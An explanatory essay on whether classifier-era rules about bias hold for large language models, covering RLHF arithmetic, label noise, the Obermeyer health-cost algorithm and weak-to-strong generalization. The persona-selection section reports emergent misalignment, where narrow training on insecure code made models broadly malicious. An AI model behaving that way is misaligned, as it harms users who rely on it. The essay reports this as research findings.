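# What classifier-era ideas about bias get right and wrong about large language models

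## How classifiers and language models are trained, and the rules to be tested

Researchers who study bias in machine learning examine how systems that learn from data come to make systematic errors, treat groups of people differently or repeat stereotypes. Much of their working knowledge dates from about 2012 to 2020, when they mostly studied supervised classifiers. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "repay" or "default", or "interview" or "reject". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from enormous collections of text, and developers then modify them in several further stages. These models now do some of the jobs that classifiers used to do, such as screening résumés. People who worry about bias in them often rely on rules of thumb from the classifier years,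 and whether those rules still hold depends on how each kind of model is made.

### A supervised classifier

Suppose a company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, and wants a program to pick whom to interview. For each past applicant, the company has a record x (degree, years of experience, the words of the résumé) and a label y, which is 1 for a good candidate and 0 for a poor one. A learning algorithm takes these pairs and returns a function f, the classifier, which predicts a new applicant's label from that applicant's record alone.

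To say how good the guesses are, one needs a loss ℓ(ŷ, y), the cost of guessing ŷ when the label is y. Training looks for a function with a low average loss over the n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

as a stand-in for the expected loss over everyone who might apply. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, shows that the best classifier generally comes down to a score and a threshold. The score r(x) is the probability that y = 1 for someone with record x. If the two possible mistakes cost the same, the company should interview whenever r(x) is above 1/2. If interviewing a poor candidate costs three times as much as missing a good one, the expected cost of an interview is 3(1 − r) and that of a rejection is r, so the threshold rises to 3/4.

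This arithmetic works the same way whether or not the label means what the company hopes it means. Few companies have a record of which candidates were good. They have records of past decisions, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased advice from hiring software, notes that developers often train hiring tools on these. In that case y = 1 means that a recruiter once said yes, and the best possible classifier is the one that imitates the recruiters most closely. The company could use managers' later performance ratings instead, but those exist only for the people it hired. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the same gap in lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

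To check the classifier, the company holds back some of its labelled examples, runs the classifier on them and counts the mistakes. These test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and the theory assumes that all of them are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the classifier's guesses cannot affect. The test therefore predicts performance on next year's applicants only so far as they resemble last year's. If the same recruiters labelled both sets, the test also counts guesses that reproduce their prejudices as correct.

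### From pretraining to the prompt

Developers build a language model in stages, and at each stage something different stands in the place of the label.

The first stage is pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a vast number of positions. Formally this is still classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels. The correct label is the next token of the document, so the labels come from everyone whose writing ended up in the training data, including journalists, novelists, forum users and people who write job advertisements. Hardly any of them thought they were labelling anything. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, describes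 the goal of this training as approximating the distribution of human text as closely as possible, and argues that a model that comes close will also capture much of what lies behind the text, including stereotypes.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little on its own except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a base model of this kind, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

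The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting what text a model has trained on, defines supervised fine-tuning as training on pairs of a prompt and a response, with the same next-token loss as before. The response now serves as the label. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a dataset of some 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The more recent Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million examples, and Lambert reports that most of them are synthetic, generated by other language models such as GPT-4o. A model's labels at this stage may therefore be the output of an older model, which was itself trained on labels.

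Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the next step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which they broke up into pairs; nine answers make 36 pairs. On these they trained a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. For a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is

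−log σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between the two rewards then gives the odds that a person would prefer A. A difference of 1, for instance, corresponds to a probability of about 0.73.

This stage most resembles the hiring screener, because people judge cases and a model learns to predict their judgements. The labels are less clear-cut, though. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose judgements were not in the training data. Lambert also points out that a comparison can be useful even when both answers are wrong. According to Lambert, comparisons come from paid professional workforces, users who click on one of two answers, and other AI models acting as judges, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix behind the latest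 models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that AI judges scale well but may pass on their own biases.

In the next step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. The model learns from scores on its own answers instead of from labels, so the human judgements collected in the previous step affect it only through the reward model's generalization from them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used no new human judgements for this stage and took every score from a reward model that another group had already published. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that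 their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values at large. Resnik argues that RLHF replaces the poorly understood biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a far smaller number of raters.

Most current recipes add to this sequence or replace parts of it. Direct preference optimization trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers replace the reward model with a fixed program that marks each answer right or wrong, so the "label" comes from an answer key or a rule. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, went through a further step in which specialist models were used to teach a single final model. Alignment training is a convenient name for everything after pretraining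 that turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions and norms. It has taken a small but growing share of the computing. Lambert puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

The prompt comes after training and has no real counterpart in a classifier. An employer can screen applicants with a language model without training anything, by writing an instruction, often in a system message that applicants never see. The employer may also add ten old résumés with the decision on each. Those decisions are labels, like the ones used to train a classifier, but they don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The change in behaviour they cause is called in-context learning, and it can be considerable. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, its base model,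 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples.

### Three meanings of "bias"

A hiring screener can be biased in three ways, and it can have any one of them without the others.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which makes estimates miss the true value in the same direction. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces this use to the statistician Ronald Fisher. A screener that overrates every applicant by the same amount is biased in this sense, even if no group is worse off. The usual causes are an unrepresentative sample and inaccurate measurement. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of inaccurate measurement in lending, where credit records have counted only loans from formal institutions and so understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally. This kind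 of error is called label bias when it occurs in the training labels and affects one group more than another.

The second meaning is unequal treatment or unequal outcomes between groups. Treatment is unequal if the screener answers differently when only the name on a résumé changes. Outcomes are unequal if one group gets fewer interviews overall, whatever the reason. Removing statistical error does not necessarily remove these inequalities, because accurate records of an unequal society still reflect its inequality. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect objectionable social structures, including the way the law defines crime.

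The third is stereotyped content. A language model that drafts reference letters might call the women warm and the men brilliant, even though it doesn't decide anyone's application. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) call this representational harm and distinguish it from allocational harm, the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16% conflated the two when stating their motives, naming an immediate harm such as stereotyping alongside a more distant one, usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

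Confusion over what "bias" means has continued in research on language models. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and language models and found that 155 gave no working definition of the word. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), defines it as systematic deviations that reflect "disparities, stereotypes, or inaccuracies in the training data". This definition combines all three meanings and assumes that bias comes from the training data. A remedy for one kind of bias may do nothing about another. For example, a model that no longer writes stereotypes may still treat job applicants unequally when choosing whom to interview.

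### Six rules from the classifier years

The rules below come partly from studies of bias and partly from the ordinary practice of training models for one task at a time.

1. A model copies its labels, mistakes included. The rule comes from cases like the hiring screener, in which the labels were past human decisions and the training objective rewarded agreement with them.

2. Bias enters only through the data, so fixing the data fixes the bias. A standard illustration is the hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned after it marked down graduates of women's colleges; *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, an article on combining human and computer forecasts, draws the usual moral that the fault lay in the training data and not in the computations. The belief was common enough by 2021 for Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, to write a paper against it.

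3. The last dataset decides what the model does, so later training overwrites what came before. Neural-network researchers have known since the late 1980s that a network which learns a second task can lose the first, an effect they call catastrophic forgetting.

4. Training on a narrow task changes only that task. This was a natural assumption when, as Lambert recounts, language researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each task, and nobody had much reason to ask a sentiment classifier about anything but sentiment.

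5. Behaviour is fixed when training ends. It follows from the formal picture, in which a learning algorithm returns a function, and the function gives the same record the same score until somebody retrains it.

6. Fairness is an equality of rates that one can measure on a test set. Psychometricians were already studying the fairness of educational tests in the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers later wrote down group fairness measures, which, as Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, explain, require that rates such as approvals or errors be equal across groups.

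## Three views of what a model takes from its data

Whether the six rules apply to language models depends on what a model takes from its training data, and researchers disagree about that. Some think a model reproduces its data, including the prejudices in it. Others think the people who design and deploy a model add biases of their own. A third view, which is more recent and comes from work on chatbots, is that pretraining produces a model that can imitate many kinds of writer, and later examples mostly select which kind it imitates. This section calls these the reproduction view, the design view and the selection view.

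### The reproduction view

In June 2020, Twitter users began sharing a demonstration of PULSE, a Duke University tool that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the tool has to supply the missing detail. Within a day or so, someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. VentureBeat reported that other users got a blond Samuel L. Jackson and a white Muhammad Ali.

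Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, tweeted an explanation: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The network had learned from a collection of mostly white faces. He wrote that exactly the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. The argument that followed lasted for days, and the online magazine The Gradient collected the main tweets.

LeCun had a historical reason for blaming the data. Until about 2013, engineers chose by hand which features of an image or a record a system would look at, and their choices were a major cause of bias. Deep learning systems take in raw pixels and learn their own features, which in his opinion left data as the primary source. He did not think that choosing one standard type of network over another would bias a system towards people of a certain type. He preferred to address bias by showing the network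 equal numbers of each category during training. He also granted that whoever builds on another person's pretrained model inherits its biases, which matters more now than it did then.

Resnik makes this argument about language models and goes further than LeCun, because he doesn't think better-balanced data would be enough. His argument has four steps.

1. A good language model comes close to the distribution of human text.
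2. Such a model also picks up much of the hidden structure behind the text, which includes stereotypes as well as grammar and a rough knowledge of physics.
3. Nothing in the training objective separates the parts of the structure that people want from the parts they don't.
4. So a model that succeeds at its objective will contain harmful biases, and they follow from its design.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Resnik illustrates with three statements about nurses. A nurse is a healthcare worker, which is true by definition. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true in America today and is harmless to rely on. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is also statistically true, but a guest who assumed that the woman in a dress was a nurse and the man in a suit was not would give offence. A model that learns only from which words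 occur together learns all three as the same kind of fact. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" more often than near "theater", just as it appears near "she" more often than near "he".

A model can also learn a stereotype without having read a sentence that states it. Resnik points out that "Les Misérables" and "Thermopylae" rarely appear together, yet both appear near "outnumbered", and a model can connect them through that word. Longer chains of shared words can connect terms in the same way. A developer who deleted every openly sexist sentence from the training text would therefore leave most of the evidence for the stereotype in place.

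Resnik also tries to define harmful bias precisely. He compares the model's distribution over outputs, given everything it represents about an input, with the distribution it would have without the information it ought not to use, such as a person's sex. The further apart the two distributions are, the more the output depends on that information. (His printed formula uses the reciprocal of the distance, which would give the worst score to a model that ignored sex altogether. The distance itself fits his description.) On this definition, a model can be harmfully biased while being statistically accurate, as the guest at the party might be.

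### Does the argument survive alignment training?

Few people use a base model; most use one that has also learned from human ratings. A rating can carry exactly the information that Resnik finds missing in text, which is whether an inference is acceptable. His third step is about predicting text, so it doesn't automatically apply to a model that has also been trained in another way.

Resnik offers several reasons to think the conclusion holds anyway. Raters judge answers out of context, but a phrase that offends in public may be acceptable among members of the group it describes. Norms also change. In the 1930s people looked down on those who wore glasses, and a list of prejudices made in one year won't be adequate for the next. Finally, training penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, because otherwise it may drift into gibberish that happens to earn high rewards,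 and this penalty works against the raters' corrections. Resnik compares removing bias in this way to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else.

We can calculate how much this tether to the starting model protects the old biases. In the usual form of RLHF, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the tether. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model calls an unnamed nurse "she" nine times as often as "they", and the reward for "they" is higher by 3. With β = 1, the odds on "she" fall from 9 to 9e⁻³, or about 0.45, which is a share of 31%. Halving β lowers the share to about 2%. But if the two answers receive equal rewards, the odds stay at nine to one whatever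 β is.

Despite the tether to the starting model, training can nearly eliminate a stereotype from the answers if raters notice it and mark it down. If raters miss it, or no prompt reveals it, the ideal solution leaves the starting model's preference unchanged. Real training only approximates this solution and can also shift answers that nobody rated, for better or worse.

Resnik would reply that a model's answers are the wrong evidence. A model can distinguish a fact about nurses from a stereotype about them, and avoid the stereotype when asked directly, but still rely on it elsewhere. He cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models that described African Americans favourably still judged speakers negatively for their dialect. This is a serious point about testing, but it moves the claim from what models do to what they contain, and Resnik admits that he has no proof of the latter.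 His second and third steps are also in tension. People have norms as well as stereotypes, and they constantly write about those norms in etiquette columns, court judgments and angry replies. If a model learns the hidden structure behind text, it has probably learned some of those norms too.

There is still a good argument that base models will carry stereotypes, and a reason to expect some to remain after alignment training, especially where raters did not look. Resnik acknowledges that his conclusion depends on current practice, in which one general-purpose model learns from a huge and largely unselected sample of human writing. He would rather change the design, for instance by building models that separate a word's settled meaning, which for "nurse" does not include gender, from what people commonly associate with it.

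### The design view

Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied to LeCun's tweet the same day. "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," she wrote, and pointed him to a tutorial she had just given with a colleague at a computer vision conference. Its message, as VentureBeat quoted it, was that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". Gebru wanted engineers to ask how people use their technology against marginalized groups, which can happen even if a model is trained on a perfectly balanced set of faces.

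LeCun responded with a thread of 17 tweets. He wrote that he had meant data was the cause of bias in this case, not that it was the only cause, and he listed five possible sources: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. Gebru could have accepted most of that list. But he closed by asking for an unemotional discussion, which many readers found condescending towards an expert on the subject, and she left the conversation.

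LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one network drew white faces, whereas Gebru was talking about who gets hurt and why researchers don't listen to them. Zajko (2020), a sociologist, notes in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that the participants meant different things by "bias" without saying so. He adds that "the data is biased" can serve as a criticism of AI or as a defence of it, since it places both the fault and the job of fixing it outside the field. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, similarly complained during the exchange that the phrase relieves designers of the duty to examine their own assumptions.

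There was also a technical disagreement. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, tweeted that one could train a face tool on the whole American population and still change the faces it produced by changing the loss. He wrote that almost everyone would look white with squared error, and that more people might look black with absolute error. A small example supports his general claim that the loss matters, though the effect runs in the opposite direction. Suppose a blurred patch of skin matches a light shade (0.8 on a brightness scale) in 70% of the training photographs and a dark one (0.3) in the other 30%. The guess with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.65, and the guess with the lowest absolute error is the median, 0.8. The data are the same in both cases, but the darker photographs affect the guess only if the designer chooses squared error.

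Hooker turned this kind of point into a general thesis the following year. She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset, and argues that some designs do more harm than others with the same data. For example, how long developers train a model can affect its accuracy for under-represented groups. She cares about this partly because fixing the data is demanding. *Bias in the Machine*, an article on AI ethics, summarizes her argument that developers must know in advance which attributes will lead to harm, and have complete and reliable labels for them. If design matters too, developers have remedies that don't require this knowledge or these labels.

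Some biased procedures involve no training data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area sorted children into online classes by surname in 2020. The boards were slow to hire teachers and staffed the classes at the end of the alphabet last, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Alphabetical order is harmless for organizing queues at a conference desk, but it discriminated here because of what the boards used it for. Stinson observes that "fixing the data" would have meant changing the children's names.

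Even when the problem is in the data, the phrase "biased data" gives little guidance on how to fix it. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine two colleagues. One is building a heart attack detector that misses too many cases in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the detector improves. The other is predicting which job applicants are suitable from ratings that people gave to past résumés, and his program underrates women. He also adds more women to the data, but the program doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same prejudiced source. LeCun's remedy of equalizing the numbers would therefore help only the first colleague.

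The Senegal example still holds. LeCun correctly expected the same system to produce different faces when trained on different data, while El Mhamdi kept the data fixed and changed the loss. Neither comparison rules out the other cause. The design view does contradict the rule that bias enters only through the data. Developers of language models also make more design choices that could introduce bias than developers did in 2020, since they now choose the raters, the raters' instructions, the strength of the tether and the system prompt.

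### The selection view

In both accounts so far, training puts tendencies into a model. Researchers who study chatbots have proposed that much of the later training instead brings out tendencies the model already has. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give this idea its current name and credit it to several earlier writers. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

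They start with what a model needs in order to predict text. They gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants the same job. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. To assign that continuation a high probability, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda believes. Predicting forum arguments, political speeches and novels takes the same kind of representation, so a model that predicts all of these well has learned to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and robots from science fiction.

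On this account, a chatbot is one more character. A base model given a transcript in which an assistant has answered several questions helpfully will keep writing the assistant's part, because that is how such a document would probably continue. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant. They think alignment training mostly fills in the character, for example by making it more knowledgeable or more polite, rather than replacing it with something of a different kind.

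This lets them predict the effect of a training example. They ask what sort of character would answer a prompt x with y, and predict that training on the pair will make the Assistant more like that character. They cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names in earnest would probably be living in the nineteenth century, whereas copying cannot easily explain the answer, since birds have nothing to do with the number of states. They give the same kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

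The same answer can therefore teach a model different things in different settings. Code with a security hole is consistent with an obliging assistant if the user asked for the hole, but suggests a careless or malicious one if nobody did. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child praised for bullying and a child praised for playing a bully in the school play.

The account also applies to prompts. On the Bayesian reading, the model starts with some weight on each of many hypotheses about who is writing and what the task is, and each example in the prompt raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. Marks and colleagues write about safety and say almost nothing about discrimination, but we can apply their reasoning to an employer who puts ten old résumés and hiring decisions into a prompt. If the decisions favour men, a model that only copied them would favour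 men to about the same degree. A model that infers who made the decisions might infer that the recruiter is prejudiced and extend the prejudice to mothers or older applicants, whom the examples never mention. Or it might treat the pattern as chance, because ten cases are few and it has much stronger expectations about what recruiters look for.

Marks and colleagues consider the boldest version of the selection account, that fine-tuning only updates a predictor on new evidence, somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and broke off before the result. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads", the side for the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants,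 the base model typically split about evenly between the two sides, as one would expect of a neutral predictor. Alignment training had therefore affected more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, also leaves open whether the account will hold as the later stages of training grow.

When *the persona selection model* appeared on LessWrong, one commenter objected that it could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are merely inexperienced, the commenter argued, so if models trained on such code had stayed benign, supporters could have said that the models had inferred a well-meaning beginner. A co-author replied that the security flaws in the training examples were too blatant for that, and that the right test is whether malice becomes more common than before training,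 which it did. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance. That demand seems fair because, on this account, training examples shift weight among the model's existing expectations, and outsiders seldom know what those are.

### What each view predicts

The views overlap more than one would expect from the quarrels between their supporters. LeCun's list of causes includes the objective function and deployment. Resnik argues that language models reproduce human prejudice because of their design, so he holds a version of both the reproduction view and the design view. The selection view includes much of his argument about pretraining, since the characters a model can play come from the same writers whose stereotypes worry him. The table applies each view to the six rules. Several entries extrapolate from what a view's supporters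 have written, because few of them had all six rules in mind.

| Rule from the classifier years | Reproduction view | Design view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies its labels, mistakes included | Yes, at about the rate at which the mistakes occur | Partly; the loss and the length of training can weaken or amplify a mistake | Only if the mistakes look like part of the task; the model may discount scattered errors |
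| Bias enters only through the data | Largely yes, though Resnik doubts that anyone could clean the data | No; the same data can give more or less bias | The data supply the characters, but training and prompts affect which one appears |
| Later training overwrites earlier training | No; biases from pretraining persist | It depends on how far developers let the model move | No; other characters remain available |
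| Narrow training changes only narrow behaviour | Yes if the model simply copies; Resnik expects changes to spread through learned associations | No general prediction | No; it changes whatever else such a character would do |
| Behaviour is fixed when training ends | The underlying tendencies are | The weights are, but the harm depends on use | No; each prompt is further evidence |
| Fairness is an equality of rates on a test set | A good score can hide a bias that the test did not reach | No; purpose and use matter too | The score holds for the character that the test prompts brought out |

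The views differ most clearly in their predictions about wrong labels. Suppose a fifth of the answers in a fine-tuning set are wrong at random. A model that reproduces the set should be wrong about a fifth of the time, but if the model uses the set to work out which task it has, as the selection view holds, it should often be more accurate than the answers it was trained on. If the errors always count against the same group, both views predict that the model will follow them, but only the selection view gives a reason to expect new prejudices too.

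Researchers can also test the effect of framing by training two copies of a model on identical answers, with the prompts in only one set explaining that a user asked for the bad behaviour. If the model copies answers, the framing should make little difference outside the task, but on the selection view it could make a large difference. To test the design view, they would instead keep the data the same and change only the developer's choices.

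Resnik and the Anthropic researchers both reject the old rule and hold that pretraining leaves a lasting mark, but they disagree about what a prompt can do about it. Resnik expects the bias to remain underneath whatever the prompt elicits. If the selection view is right, an employer who rewrites the system prompt may get a screener with noticeably different biases, and an audit done under the old prompt will be a poor guide to them.

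## Do models copy their labels, mistakes included?

The classifier-era rule that models copy their labels, mistakes included, is not quite true even of classifiers. A classifier learns the average label for each kind of input, so labeling mistakes matter only if they shift that average. How much they matter then depends on how people use the classifier's score. Pretrained models complicate the rule further because they have learned a good deal about many tasks before they are trained on any labels.

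### The average label

Take all the past applicants whose records look alike to the model, and suppose that reviewers approved a share p of them. If the model gives them all the score q, its average logarithmic loss on them is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. Given enough examples, the best score is therefore the proportion of similar applicants whom the reviewers approved.

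Now suppose careless reviewers get a random fifth of the labels wrong. The labels of qualified applicants then average 0.8 instead of 1, and those of unqualified applicants average 0.2 instead of 0. With a pass mark of 0.5, the classifier accepts every qualified applicant and no unqualified ones, so it makes none of the reviewers' mistakes. In general, random errors at a rate e turn an average label of p into e + (1 − 2e)p. As long as e is below one half, this keeps the applicants in the same order and on the same side of 0.5.

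The same arithmetic applies to a language model that has learned to give the wrong answer with probability 0.2. If it always gives its most likely answer, it never repeats the mistake, but if it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, it repeats the mistake a fifth of the time. A model may therefore be more accurate than its noisy labels just because it averaged them, even if it did not identify the task in the way the selection view describes.

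Averaging doesn't remove errors that always fall on the same group. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 500 qualified applicants, and the records clearly show who is qualified. The reviewers approve every qualified applicant in group A but wrongly reject 20% of those in group B. A model given each applicant's group, or data that reveals it, will score the qualified applicants 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The table shows what happens to these applicants under several ways of using the labels or scores.

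| Method | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reviewers | 500 | 400 |
| Accept every score above 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Accept every score above 5/6 | 500 | 0 |
| Fill 500 places by lot from those the reviewers approved | about 278 | about 222 |
| Fill 500 places from the top of the ranking | 500 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the model reverses all 100 wrongful rejections, and an auditor who looked only at its decisions would find nothing wrong. But the scores are still biased, and this affects decisions if the employer decides that interviewing a poor candidate is five times as bad as missing a good one, which raises the pass mark to 5/6, or if there are only 500 places to fill. In either case, the model selects no one from group B, which is far worse than what the reviewers did. If the same 100 mistakes had been spread evenly across both groups, everyone would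 have scored 0.9, giving neither group an advantage.

With the same labels and the same model, this kind of label bias can therefore cause anything from no harm to total exclusion, and "copying" doesn't describe either extreme well.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to rank patients and find those who need a place most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

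Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital to compare the software's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

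The software predicted what each patient would cost, and its labels, which came from insurance claims, had no mistakes in the ordinary sense. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients in this sample cost slightly more on average than White patients ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), but they also had more active chronic illnesses (1.9 each compared with 1.2).

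An ordinary test on held-back data would have missed the problem. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, reports that the predictions of cost were equally good for both groups. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped either, for the same reason that more records of women didn't help the second of Suresh and Guttag's two colleagues. Predicting something else does help. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a more direct measure of medical need makes the selection more accurate and more equitable.

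### Students that outperform their teachers

The hospital software learned only from its training data. A pretrained language model might already have learned enough to recognize that some of its labels are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a model would use what it had learned in this way. They wanted to learn how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisors and followed three steps.

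1. Fine-tune the small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a much stronger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

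If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. EleutherAI, a research group that used the same measure, points out that a student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would recover none of the gap and score 0.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, including ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Results on chess puzzles varied, and students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of it.

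Burns and colleagues improved on this by adding a term to the loss that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

More recent work has almost closed the gap on some tasks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether each of a teacher's answers was right from the teacher's internal activations. They then trained the student only on the answers rated most likely to be right. In one test on multiple-choice questions, the teacher was right 53% of the time, and the student was right 79% of the time before training. Training on a random selection of the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy to 86%, although copying those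 answers would have lowered it. Training on the highest-rated answers raised it to 87%, as high as training on correct answers did.

The trusted answers don't have to be very accurate. On competition mathematics, about 31% of the answers the filter kept were wrong, yet a student that began at 18.9% accuracy reached 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for one trained on correct answers. Still, the filter has to be trained on questions with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had plenty of those for general knowledge and mathematics. An employer has no known right answers for hiring, and a filter trained on past decisions would learn to treat whatever prejudice they contained as correct.

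### Which mistakes a student inherits

The students' improvement is odd because their training rewards them only for matching the teacher. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data the student should end up imitating the teacher perfectly. They saw this begin to happen when the student was much stronger than the teacher. Its accuracy at predicting people's preferences often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once.

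*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) derives the same pattern for linear regression. The student beats the teacher only when it has enough of the teacher's labels to learn the task, but not so many that it also learns the teacher's errors. The paper cites a large 2025 study of language models in which additional labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. So the old rule holds once a model has trained on enough labels, but training often stops before that point.

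What the student learns before then depends on which inputs it treats as alike. A small model may mislabel a sentence because of a quirk in its wording. If the student groups sentences by meaning, such mistakes are scattered across its groups and partly cancel out, as the careless reviewers' mistakes did. The student may also have learned things that the teacher hasn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with only 70% accuracy, and proposes that their knowledge is complementary.

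To test how much the pattern of mistakes matters, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. When the errors were random, the student model often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest texts, the student picked up the errors much faster. Long texts are easy to recognize, so these errors were easy to predict and copy.

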